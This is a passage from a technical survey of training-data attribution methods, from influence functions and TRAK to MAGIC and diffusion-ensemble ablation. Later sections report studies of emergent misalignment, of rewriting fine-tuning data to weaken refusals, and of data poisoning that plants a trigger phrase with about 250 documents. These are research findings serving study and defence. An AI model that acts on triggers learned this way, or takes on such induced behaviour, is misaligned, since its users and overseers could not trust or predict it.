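If $\eta k$ is 100, the multiplier is about 1 for a curvature of 1, 63 for 0.01 and 99.5 for 0.0001, and it approaches 100 as the curvature approaches zero. An influence function with damping of 0.01 gives nearly the same multipliers, except at a curvature of 0.01, where it gives 50. So the length of training sets the limit that researchers otherwise have to choose by setting the damping. SOURCE requires storing a few checkpoints, and each segment takes roughly as much computation as one influence-function calculation.

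### Datamodels and TRAK

Researchers can also learn the effect of the data by retraining many times. To build a datamodel for a query, they train models on many random subsets $S_j$ of the data, record each model's output $f_j$ for the query, and fit a linear regression:

$$\min_{\beta,\, c} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( c + \sum_{i \in S_j} \beta_i - f_j \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|.$$

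The coefficient $\beta_i$ estimates how much including example $i$ changes the output on average. The last term, a penalty on the size of the coefficients, sets many of them to zero.

The two examples allow only four training sets for the three-weight model. It predicts 0 with no examples, 1.5 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 1 with both. Without the penalty, the best linear fit to these four predictions gives the examples coefficients of 1.25 and −0.25. The two examples now have four different pairs of scores, each correct for what it measures.

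| Measure, after training to an exact fit | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution added up over the training run | +2 | −1 |
| Unrolled influence | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | +1 | −0.5 |
| Datamodel coefficient | +1.25 | −0.25 |

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports that accurate datamodels may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. Developers can reuse these models for any number of queries, but few could afford to train so many large ones.

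TRAK uses far fewer models. It treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights, so that each training example's gradient plays the role of its input. A gradient may have millions of entries, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to shorten it to a few thousand numbers, which roughly preserves inner products between gradients. It then adapts a formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression:

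$$\text{scores} = \phi(q)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q.$$

$\phi(q)$ is the query's shortened gradient, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the training examples' shortened gradients. The diagonal matrix $Q$ multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability that the model gives its correct answer, which reduces scores the most for examples the model has learned confidently. TRAK averages the parts of this formula over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then shrinks small scores to zero. The method is closely related to computing an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix in the space of shortened gradients.

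At 4,000 32-bit numbers per gradient, the gradients for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take up 0.8 gigabytes per model. Park and colleagues report that TRAK matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

They also tested whether removing the training examples that TRAK ranked highest would change a model's output. They trained models to match images with captions, chose 100 image-caption pairs from outside the training data, and retrained without the 400 top-ranked examples for each pair. The similarity that the model assigned to the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 most similar training examples lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the 400 that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. TRAK therefore found a small group of examples, less than 0.5 percent of the training data, with a large combined effect, but it did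 not isolate a single responsible example.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score to compare attribution methods. To predict the output of a model retrained on a random subset, a method adds up its scores for the examples in that subset. If $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, then

$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big( \big\{ f(q; S_j) \big\}_{j},\; \big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i \big\}_{j} \Big).$$

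A method's overall score is its average over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the actual one.

The score uses only ranks, so a method can do well while getting the size of every effect wrong. In the three-weight model, the contributions +2 and −1 give predictions of 0, 2, −1 and 1 for the four training sets, while the true outputs are 0, 1.5, 0 and 1. The rank correlation is 0.95, even though each contribution is twice the corresponding leave-one-out effect.

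Published scores are hard to compare because researchers remove different amounts of data and treat randomness differently. All the image results below are for a ResNet-9, a small image network.

| Method | Training data | Share removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 100 models | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.36 |
| ASTRA, averaged over seeds | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.6 |
| ExPLAIND | Two CIFAR classes | 50% | 0.06 |
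| TracIn | Two CIFAR classes | 50% | 0.05 |
| TRAK, one model | Two CIFAR classes | 50% | 0.05 |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Earlier methods in the MAGIC test | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.25 |

Park and colleagues trained five models on each subset and averaged their outputs, which removes part of the noise from random seeds. TRAK's score fell only to 0.33 when they used several checkpoints from each of five runs instead of 100 separate models. In another test, TRAK's scores for individual examples had a correlation of just 0.26 with the nonzero datamodel coefficients. So predictions for large groups of examples can agree reasonably well even when the rankings of individual examples differ greatly.

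ExPLAIND's result is the clearest sign that an exact account of a training run does not predict the result of retraining. Its sum reproduced every decision the network made, yet its scores barely predicted how models trained on half the data would behave. Eichin and colleagues note that the scores describe a single run, while the test concerns the average run. On MNIST, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and worse than TRAK, except in a test that removed 0.1% of the training examples, where it did best.

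### Fixing the randomness

MAGIC's much higher score comes partly from a change in the question. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that no attribution method can use the data to explain differences caused by the seed. If a method predicts the output $f$ by $\hat f$, its average squared error on a given training set is

$$(\hat f - \text{average of } f)^2 + \text{variance of } f \text{ across seeds}.$$

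A better method can reduce only the first term. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, which makes the variance zero. They then ask how this particular model would have behaved if its training data had been different. To remove an image, they set its weight in the loss to zero, so the other images stay in their original batches.

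MAGIC goes through the training run from the last step to the first and calculates the exact derivative of the query's output with respect to every training example's weight. To limit storage, it keeps only a few intermediate states at a time and recomputes the others as needed. It predicts the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their derivatives.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 percent subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the losses of the retrained networks. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses, whereas the earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, because they estimate average effects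 over many seeds, but no other method here comes close to predicting what would have happened in one particular run.

MAGIC comes closest so far to answering the question about the pen. If the developer kept the seed and the training code, MAGIC could estimate how much each photograph raised this network's score for "keyboard" over "ballpoint pen". However, the seed stays fixed, so these estimates do not show whether another seed would have avoided the mistake. Averaging MAGIC's results over several seeds would describe the training procedure in general, but would require repeating the whole calculation for each seed.

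Because a derivative describes only small changes, the predictions also become less accurate as the share of removed data grows, and the loss is noticeable at 20 percent. The correlations come from random subsets, so they do not directly test removing the photographs that MAGIC ranks highest.

MAGIC also needs a training procedure whose result changes smoothly when the data weights change, and many standard procedures do not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps before the recorded run was enough to make training smooth. But the attribution then leaves out any influence the data had during those early steps.

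Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a query took about 15 minutes on one processor, much less than TRAK or EK-FAC needed. For 1,000 queries, MAGIC would need as much computation as several thousand training runs, while TRAK and EK-FAC would need little more than for one query. A developer could use MAGIC to investigate one serious error in a small network, but not to explain every answer of a large language model.

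### Where the errors come from

Even with a complete record of training, approximate unrolling can be quite inaccurate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured these errors by leaving one example out of a single training step and then continuing with the original batches. This test is narrower than removing the example from the whole run, but it isolates the effect that the unrolling formula describes.

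One large source of error was that earlier formulas assumed plain gradient descent on batches, although developers usually train with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that follows its running averages as well as the weights, and compared both versions with the results of retraining.

| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Correlation, plain formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
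|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but the correlations were still low at the higher learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of a change as linear at each step, and much less came from rounding and other hardware effects. Larger steps make the linear approximation worse, and its errors accumulate over the rest of the run. The formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly when they were used near the end of training, at all three learning rates tested on MNIST.

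These low correlations are compatible with MAGIC's results. MAGIC differentiates through the optimizer that training actually used, requires smooth training, and predicts the combined effect of hundreds or thousands of examples over a whole run. The effect of a single example at a single step is much smaller and harder to estimate. Deng and colleagues leave analyzing MAGIC's errors to future work.

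A formula that uses only information from the original run ranked the training examples by the size of the errors in their influence estimates, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true one. A developer could therefore flag unreliable estimates without retraining. Estimates for examples used early in a long run will often be unreliable, because the effects of those examples pass through the most later steps.

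## What attribution finds in language models

Researchers trace a large language model's answers to its pretraining data, the large body of general text it is trained on first. They use influence functions and less compute-intensive gradient methods because MAGIC takes too much compute. The texts ranked highest often look relevant, but showing that the model learned the behavior from them is harder.

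### Facts and arithmetic

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential texts were related to the output more abstractly. Surprisingly, influence scores fell almost to zero when key phrases came in the opposite order. A text that names a capital and then its country may therefore get a score near zero for a query that names the country first, although both concern the same fact.

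*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data. The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, linear equations or the slope of a line between two points.

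The top 500 passages contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they did find answers to individual steps in the sample, but in passages outside the top 500. Passages that explained a method ranked higher. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas its influence on one factual question usually did not predict its influence on another.

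This suggests that the models learned general procedures. However, the sample covered only part of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare passages outside it might matter more. They think this is unlikely, partly because questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked the same correlations. The models also answered half the factual questions incorrectly, which may have lowered the rank of passages containing the right answer.

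Chang and colleagues searched all the pretraining data of their 8-billion-parameter model. Their gradient method, TrackStar, calculates the gradient of the loss on each text, rescales its entries by their typical size during training, and reduces it to about 65,000 numbers. It gives less weight to directions shared by all queries of one type, such as those that reflect the question's wording. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1 before taking inner products.

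The last step matters because long passages often have large gradients. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), a relevant sentence's gradient is also (1, 0), and a long, mostly irrelevant passage's gradient is (3, 4). The inner products with the query are 1 and 3, so the long passage ranks first. After scaling, they are 1 and 0.6, so the relevant sentence does. In a simplified version of TrackStar, the top ten included a passage stating the fact for 1.5 percent of facts without this step and 39 percent with it. But a scaled score leaves out the size of the text's gradient, so it no longer estimates how much the output would change without the text.

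The full method reached 52 percent, while a keyword search reached 85 percent. But as in the smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, one more training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than a step on the keyword search's passages did, by an average of 2.11 percent compared with 0.83 percent.

For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the data, nearly 40 percent of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Roughly another 40 percent matched at least part of a name in the fact, and some of these supported it indirectly. For a query about a man's native language, for example, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other passages had no visible connection to the fact. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

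### Why relevant texts are weak evidence

Pretraining data are so large that many methods can find ten relevant texts for almost any query. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and the top-ranked text describes a hotel in Warsaw. The text may have made the model more likely to produce "Warsaw" in any context, without necessarily teaching it anything about capitals. Or it may have had no effect, and its gradient resembles that of the completed sentence only because both contain the word "Warsaw". Reading the text doesn't show which explanation is right. A reader can also dismiss a text that did change the model because it looks irrelevant.

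The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that changes in a model's parameters need not correspond to changes in its behavior.

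A better test requires cases in which researchers already know which texts the model needed.

### Removing a pattern and searching for it

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all the training data and another on the same data with the sentences that had a certain property removed. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, and checked whether influence scores for those questions ranked the removed sentences highest.

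For the grammatical part of the study, they trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. To rank the training data, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which removes most of the influence common to both. The table shows the results for training on 5.6 billion tokens, using K-FAC to approximate the loss's curvature.

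| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Share of top ten from removed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75% | 50% | 30% |

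The influence scores carry information about the removed sentences. K-FAC did best on all four patterns, while removed sentences made up only 15 percent of TrackStar's top ten for the "which" questions and 20 percent for the reflexive pronouns ("himself" and "herself").

But a method can find sentences with the right pattern even when there is little sign that the model learned the pattern from them. Precision was highest for the "there are" sentences, where removing the pattern from the training data reduced accuracy by only 7 points, possibly because the filter missed some examples. For reflexive pronouns, precision was higher in models trained on less data. Yet with 68 million tokens of training data, removing the sentences with reflexive pronouns raised accuracy slightly, from 58 to 62 percent.

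Some of the test questions may also have been included by chance. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the data for reflexive pronouns, the model's answers at 5.6 billion tokens went from right to wrong on 354 questions, but from wrong to right on 103. The two models were trained on their data in different orders, and the experiment used only one seed, so removing the sentences probably did not cause all 354 changes.

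Sindlinger and colleagues also ran a keyword search, BM25, which scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For reflexive pronouns, all of its top ten sentences were among those removed, compared with 30 percent for K-FAC. This case was easy for a keyword search because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, and the researchers had used the pronouns to select the sentences for removal. The search matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two patterns. For "not playing anymore", the test sentences differ only in "not", which appears in many irrelevant sentences.

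### Facts and indirect evidence

Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. For each fact, at least ten training sentences named both entities, such as the city and the country. A model passed only if it ranked the right answer first for three different wordings of the question.

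The model trained on all of Wikipedia got 20.5 percent of the facts right. For each of these, the researchers removed every sentence that named both entities, and sentences that named only one of them if that entity was not too common. A new model trained on the rest still got 17.3 percent right. It missed 261 facts that the first model got right but got 158 right that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can help with another question. For example, without "Warsaw" as a competing answer, the model may choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

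For the facts that only the full model got right, at most 26 percent of the top ten sentences named both entities. The highest figure for a model trained on more general text was 35 percent. Both are far above chance, since only a tiny fraction of the training sentences concern any one fact. The keyword search did worse, but the comparison was unfair. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one score from the other left only "France" to search for. The search did much better with only the correct sentence.

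With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences in the top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19 percent named both. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling each gradient to length 1, a step they adopted from TrackStar. This scaling stops long passages from dominating the list but gives a name more weight in a very short text. A smaller share of the sentences expressed the right relation for the wrong entity, such as the capital of another country.

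A sentence that names only Paris can still help a model name the capital of France, by making "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about cities. Some of these sentences were among those the researchers had removed, although they counted as misses in the precision figures. The figures therefore probably understate how many of the top sentences mattered, but they also show that the model's answer may not depend on texts that state the fact.

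The grammatical tests produced similar indirect evidence. Many of the top-ranked sentences without a reflexive pronoun had a related structure, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) that supports counting such sentences as causes. In that experiment, which covered 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences without the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

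Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the sentences that the influence scores ranked highest, so their experiment cannot show how many of the unexpected ones were mistakes. Their largest model had only 356 million parameters, and larger models might learn facts differently. Chang and colleagues found that with larger models and longer training, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact.

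### A concept as the target

Part of the difficulty comes from using the loss on one response as the behavior to explain, since that loss reflects wording and topic as well as the trait of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced it with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as being "evil" or flattering the user. If $a(q)$ is the list of neuron values that the query $q$ produces in one layer and $v$ is the direction, the inner product $v \cdot a(q)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. The influence of training example $z$ on it is

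$$-\nabla \big(v \cdot a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

For example, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, neuron values of (2, 1) give a score of 2.0 and values of (1, −1) give −0.2. A training example has high influence if giving it more weight in training would raise this score, whatever words the response contains.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive opinions or mathematical mistakes. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential, retrained the models and had another language model rate from 0 to 100 how evil or sycophantic their answers were.

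Removing the top examples reduced the unwanted trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets and traits. In the reverse experiment, training on just the most influential examples from the insecure-code dataset produced an evil score roughly ten times that of a model trained on the whole dataset, which scored about 1.

In one case, a fine-tuned model gave a violent answer to a query about taking revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Kowal and colleagues grouped the most influential training data by topic. Ordinary influence functions gave topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave topics such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly from the harmful half of the data.

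On more realistic data, the advantage largely disappeared. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they kept only the very small part of the data that each method rated safest, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10 percent.

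The best result came from a method that measures how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction, without using gradients. A model trained on the 5 percent of the data that this method rated safest had an evil score of only 0.8 and still scored 67 for following instructions. Training on less data generally lowered the evil score anyway, so the choice of examples may not account for the whole improvement. The method took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. But it sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, whose connection to evil behavior is less direct.

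These experiments involved retraining the models, so they are better evidence of causes than a list of relevant texts. But they concern a general trait and large groups of examples, and a trait may be spread thinly over a whole dataset. Successful filtering doesn't show which examples produced a particular answer.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An influence score predicts what happens when an example gets slightly more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked each model's fine-tuning examples by influence on this behavior and selected 2.5 percent from each end of the ranking.

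The selected examples made sense. In one that supposedly encouraged abstention, the prompt asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that a fictional character has none. In one that supposedly discouraged abstention, the prompt asked whether two obscure pieces of music were similar, "or not something you know?", and the response compared them confidently.

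Luo and colleagues then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses. They retrained each model with its training data in the same order, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison. Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the behavior in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made all four models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made them abstain less. Both effects were much larger than with random examples.

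The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B, this time for refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's scores on two safety tests, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, where a higher score is safer. The influential examples are those that supposedly encouraged refusals.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random |
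|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84.1 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Delete | 82.5 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Double the weight | 81.6 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 85.9 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 79.5 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 41.6 | 63.1 | 33.4 | 34.6 |

Deleting these examples lowered the scores less than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered the scores slightly. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if the examples were an important source of the refusals. Rewriting the examples had far larger effects, although on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to discourage refusals worked nearly as well. Rewriting to encourage refusals also cut the model's score on XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests it should not refuse, from 51.6 to 25.2.

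Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can identify good places to intervene even when reweighting has little effect. This helps a developer who wants to change a model, but it doesn't explain how the model came to behave as it does. Rewriting an example's response shows what the model could have learned from the example, while deleting the example tests whether the original response made a difference. Deletion may have had little effect because the remaining data contained many similar examples, as with the two copies of an article.

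The weak effects of deletion seem to conflict with the results of Kowal and colleagues, probably because half of each dataset in their main experiments encouraged bad behavior, so there was a strong, concentrated cause to remove. Luo and colleagues changed a small part of an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, which is closer to what a developer faces when investigating an unexpected answer.

### Different methods, different texts

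A reader might trust the result more if several methods picked out the same texts. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds: those based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, and scored 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

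One test used the scores from one method to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only when one was based on shared words and the other on similar meaning. The pattern was much the same across models, so it probably reflects what the methods measure.

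Even two gradient methods can disagree. Simple gradient similarity and an influence function with a Hessian had a negligible average rank correlation, although the scores of one predicted the pairwise choices of the other well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the whole ranking. But a ranking consists of pairwise choices, so good agreement on random pairs should produce a clear correlation. Their prediction test fits a separate formula for each query, and the formula can reverse the scores if that improves the fit. The two methods therefore probably ranked documents in a similar order for some queries and in a partly reversed order for others. This would be worse than random disagreement for anyone trying to explain one answer, because a text near the top of one list could be near the bottom of the other.

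A method's implementation also affects its rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying K-FAC or its more accurate version to the same model. The third simplifies the query's gradient instead of shortening every gradient at random. The first two gave almost the same rankings, but their rank correlations with the third were only 0.20 to 0.75. The share of removed sentences in the top ten changed much less.

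Which method performs best also depends on the test. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model a little further on its own output, trained another copy to make that output less likely, and looked for the training texts whose loss differed most between the two. One training step on the top ten texts from this method changed the probability of the output by 78 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for a keyword search, 8.9 percent for TrackStar and 8.8 percent for random texts.

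TrackStar thus did no better than chance here, although it had easily beaten a keyword search in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's adjustment for the type of query, used whole generated sentences instead of short factual answers, and counted decreases in probability as well as increases. For each of four outputs, they also retrained a model on literary texts without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages. The loss on those outputs rose most when they removed the passages chosen by their own method, but four outputs are too few to show which method is best.

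## When no single training example is responsible

Attribution methods may pick out different texts partly because no single text matters much. If a million examples all have tiny effects of similar size, small errors in the estimates decide which ones rank highest. In research at MIT, Zheng Dai and David Gifford argue that this becomes normal as training sets grow, because each example then has less effect on any particular output. They call this decline attribution decay.

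They tested the idea on diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, using a neural network that predicts which part of the current picture is noise. The starting noise and the network's weights together determine the final image, so one can ask what the same noise would have produced if a certain picture had not been in the training data.

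### Switching off the parts that saw an image

To answer that question without retraining for every picture, Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, use a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models that generate an image together by averaging their noise predictions. Each component trains on a different selection of the data. Four components are enough for six images, A to F:

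| Component | Training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Switching off components 1 and 2 removes A. The other two components were not trained on A, but between them they were trained on all five remaining images. This works for every image because each was used to train a different pair of components. The number of combinations grows very quickly as components are added. With 22 components and each image used to train 11 of them, there are 705,432 combinations, so a small ensemble can cover a large training set.

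The remaining model was never trained on the image, but it isn't quite the model that retraining would produce. It has half as many components, and in the example, both of them were trained on F, while each of the other remaining images was used to train only one. These differences can also change the generated picture, so they probably make a removed image look more important than it was.

### The counterfactual radius

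Dai and Gifford generate an image $y$, then regenerate it from the same noise without each source in turn. A source can be one training picture or everything by one artist. If $y_{-i}$ is the version without source $i$ and $d$ measures the distance between two images, the counterfactual radius is

$$r(y) = \max_i \, d(y, y_{-i}).$$

The radius is the largest change to the image that removing any one source can cause. If three removals change the image by 3, 8 and 5, the radius is 8. If the radius is zero, Dai and Gifford call the image unattributable, because for every source there is a model trained without it that still produces exactly the same image.

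The full results appeared in Nature Communications in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The typical radius shrank as an inverse power of the amount of training data, so each tenfold increase in data divided it by the same factor. Sarp Kerem Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (The Art Newspaper, 2026) reproduces one picture alongside the versions the model would have generated without each of 744 artists.

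This decline could have been an artifact of the unusual architecture, so Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets, without switching anything off, and found the same decline. It could also have occurred because one picture is a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, but the radius still shrank when they kept the removed fraction constant. This result is more surprising, because removing one image in 256 from a set of 8,192 means removing 32 images. The decline also persisted when they fixed the number of passes through the data, used models that follow text prompts or class labels, and tried four measures of similarity.

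The 2024 paper compares switching off components with retraining in more detail, using 384 small images. For each generated image, Dai and Gifford listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. When they removed images by switching off components, the two lists shared at least one image in 272 of 1,024 cases. When they retrained instead, the number was 283. Chance would give about 159. The two methods therefore behave similarly overall, but the test doesn't show that they pick out the same training images for the same output.

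When the training set was small, the source whose removal changed the output most usually contained an image that looked like the output. This resemblance faded as the training set grew. Some generated digits were nearly identical to one of the 8,192 training images, yet removing that image made no visible difference.

Images with a radius of exactly zero were rare. Dai and Gifford found 14 among 3,731 digits generated by an ensemble that could output only black or white pixels. For this test they divided about 60,000 training digits into 190 groups of roughly 316, and removing any one group left all 14 images unchanged. However, each component was trained on only about a tenth of the data, so removing a group disabled far fewer components than in the main experiments.

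### From "not needed" to "not responsible"

Dai concludes that if the output doesn't change when a piece of data is gone, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". The average height of a group is a counterexample. Suppose 1,000 people have an average height of 170.2 centimeters, reported as 170. Removing any one person of ordinary height changes the true average by a few hundredths of a centimeter at most, so the reported figure stays at 170. By Dai's reasoning, nobody's height affected it. But the figure was calculated entirely from those heights, and without the 100 tallest people, who average 185 centimeters, it would have been 169.

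In this example, every source contributes a little. Removing a source can also have no effect because the data contain a duplicate of it. In either case, the output can stay the same when any one source is removed and still change when all of them are removed. For example, a diffusion model with no training data would produce only noise.

This objection does not refute Dai's further claim that it makes little sense to attribute such an output to any *one* of the sources, but it does refute the MIT article's stronger statement that the connection to the training data has disappeared. The 2024 experiments are also evidence against that statement. When Dai and Gifford removed every picture of a certain digit from small ensembles, the ensembles generated that digit less often, and retrained models behaved similarly.

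The diffusion ensemble is poorly suited to finding out which combinations matter. In the example with six images, removing both A and F would switch off all four components. In an ensemble of 22 where half the components see each source, removing five unrelated sources leaves less than one component on average. Researchers can study a group only if they assign its members to the same components before training. Dai and Gifford acknowledge in the 2024 paper that they did not consider removing several sources together.

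Training examples can also interact in ways that adding up their individual effects would not reveal. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples designed to teach an unwanted behavior. These examples had little effect on their own. When the researchers added harmless examples in a similar format, the models learned the behavior, but showed it only in the presence of a feature that the harmless examples lacked. The models learned when to behave badly from the contrast between the two sets, so neither set alone explains the result.

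Influence also does not always shrink as the training data grow. The AI company Anthropic, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a few hundred documents that linked an unusual phrase to meaningless output. About 250 of these documents were enough to teach the link to models of every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the models did not learn the link reliably.

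The difference probably lies in how many examples teach the same thing. A model can learn what a nose looks like from thousands of portraits, so each portrait matters less as more are added. But adding ordinary text to a language model's training data adds no examples of a phrase that occurs in only 250 documents. Attribution decay should therefore be strongest for common patterns and weakest for rare ones. Even in the Anthropic experiment, though, the 250 documents had their effect together, and removing one would presumably have changed little.

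### Why copying is still possible

The image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen can reproduce some of their training pictures almost perfectly. The company Metaphysic links this to duplication, since collections of billions of web images contain many copies of popular pictures such as the *Mona Lisa*. This copying seems to conflict with the idea that no single picture matters.

Part of the answer is that the power law describes typical outputs, and copies are exceptions. In the 2024 experiments, Dai and Gifford calculated exact radii for 100 generated images from most ensembles, but for only 6 from each of the two ensembles trained on 50,000 small photographs. If one output in a thousand were a copy, a sample of 100 would contain no copies about nine times out of ten. The ensemble may also copy less than an ordinary model, because half of its components were not trained on a given picture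 and pull the average away from it.

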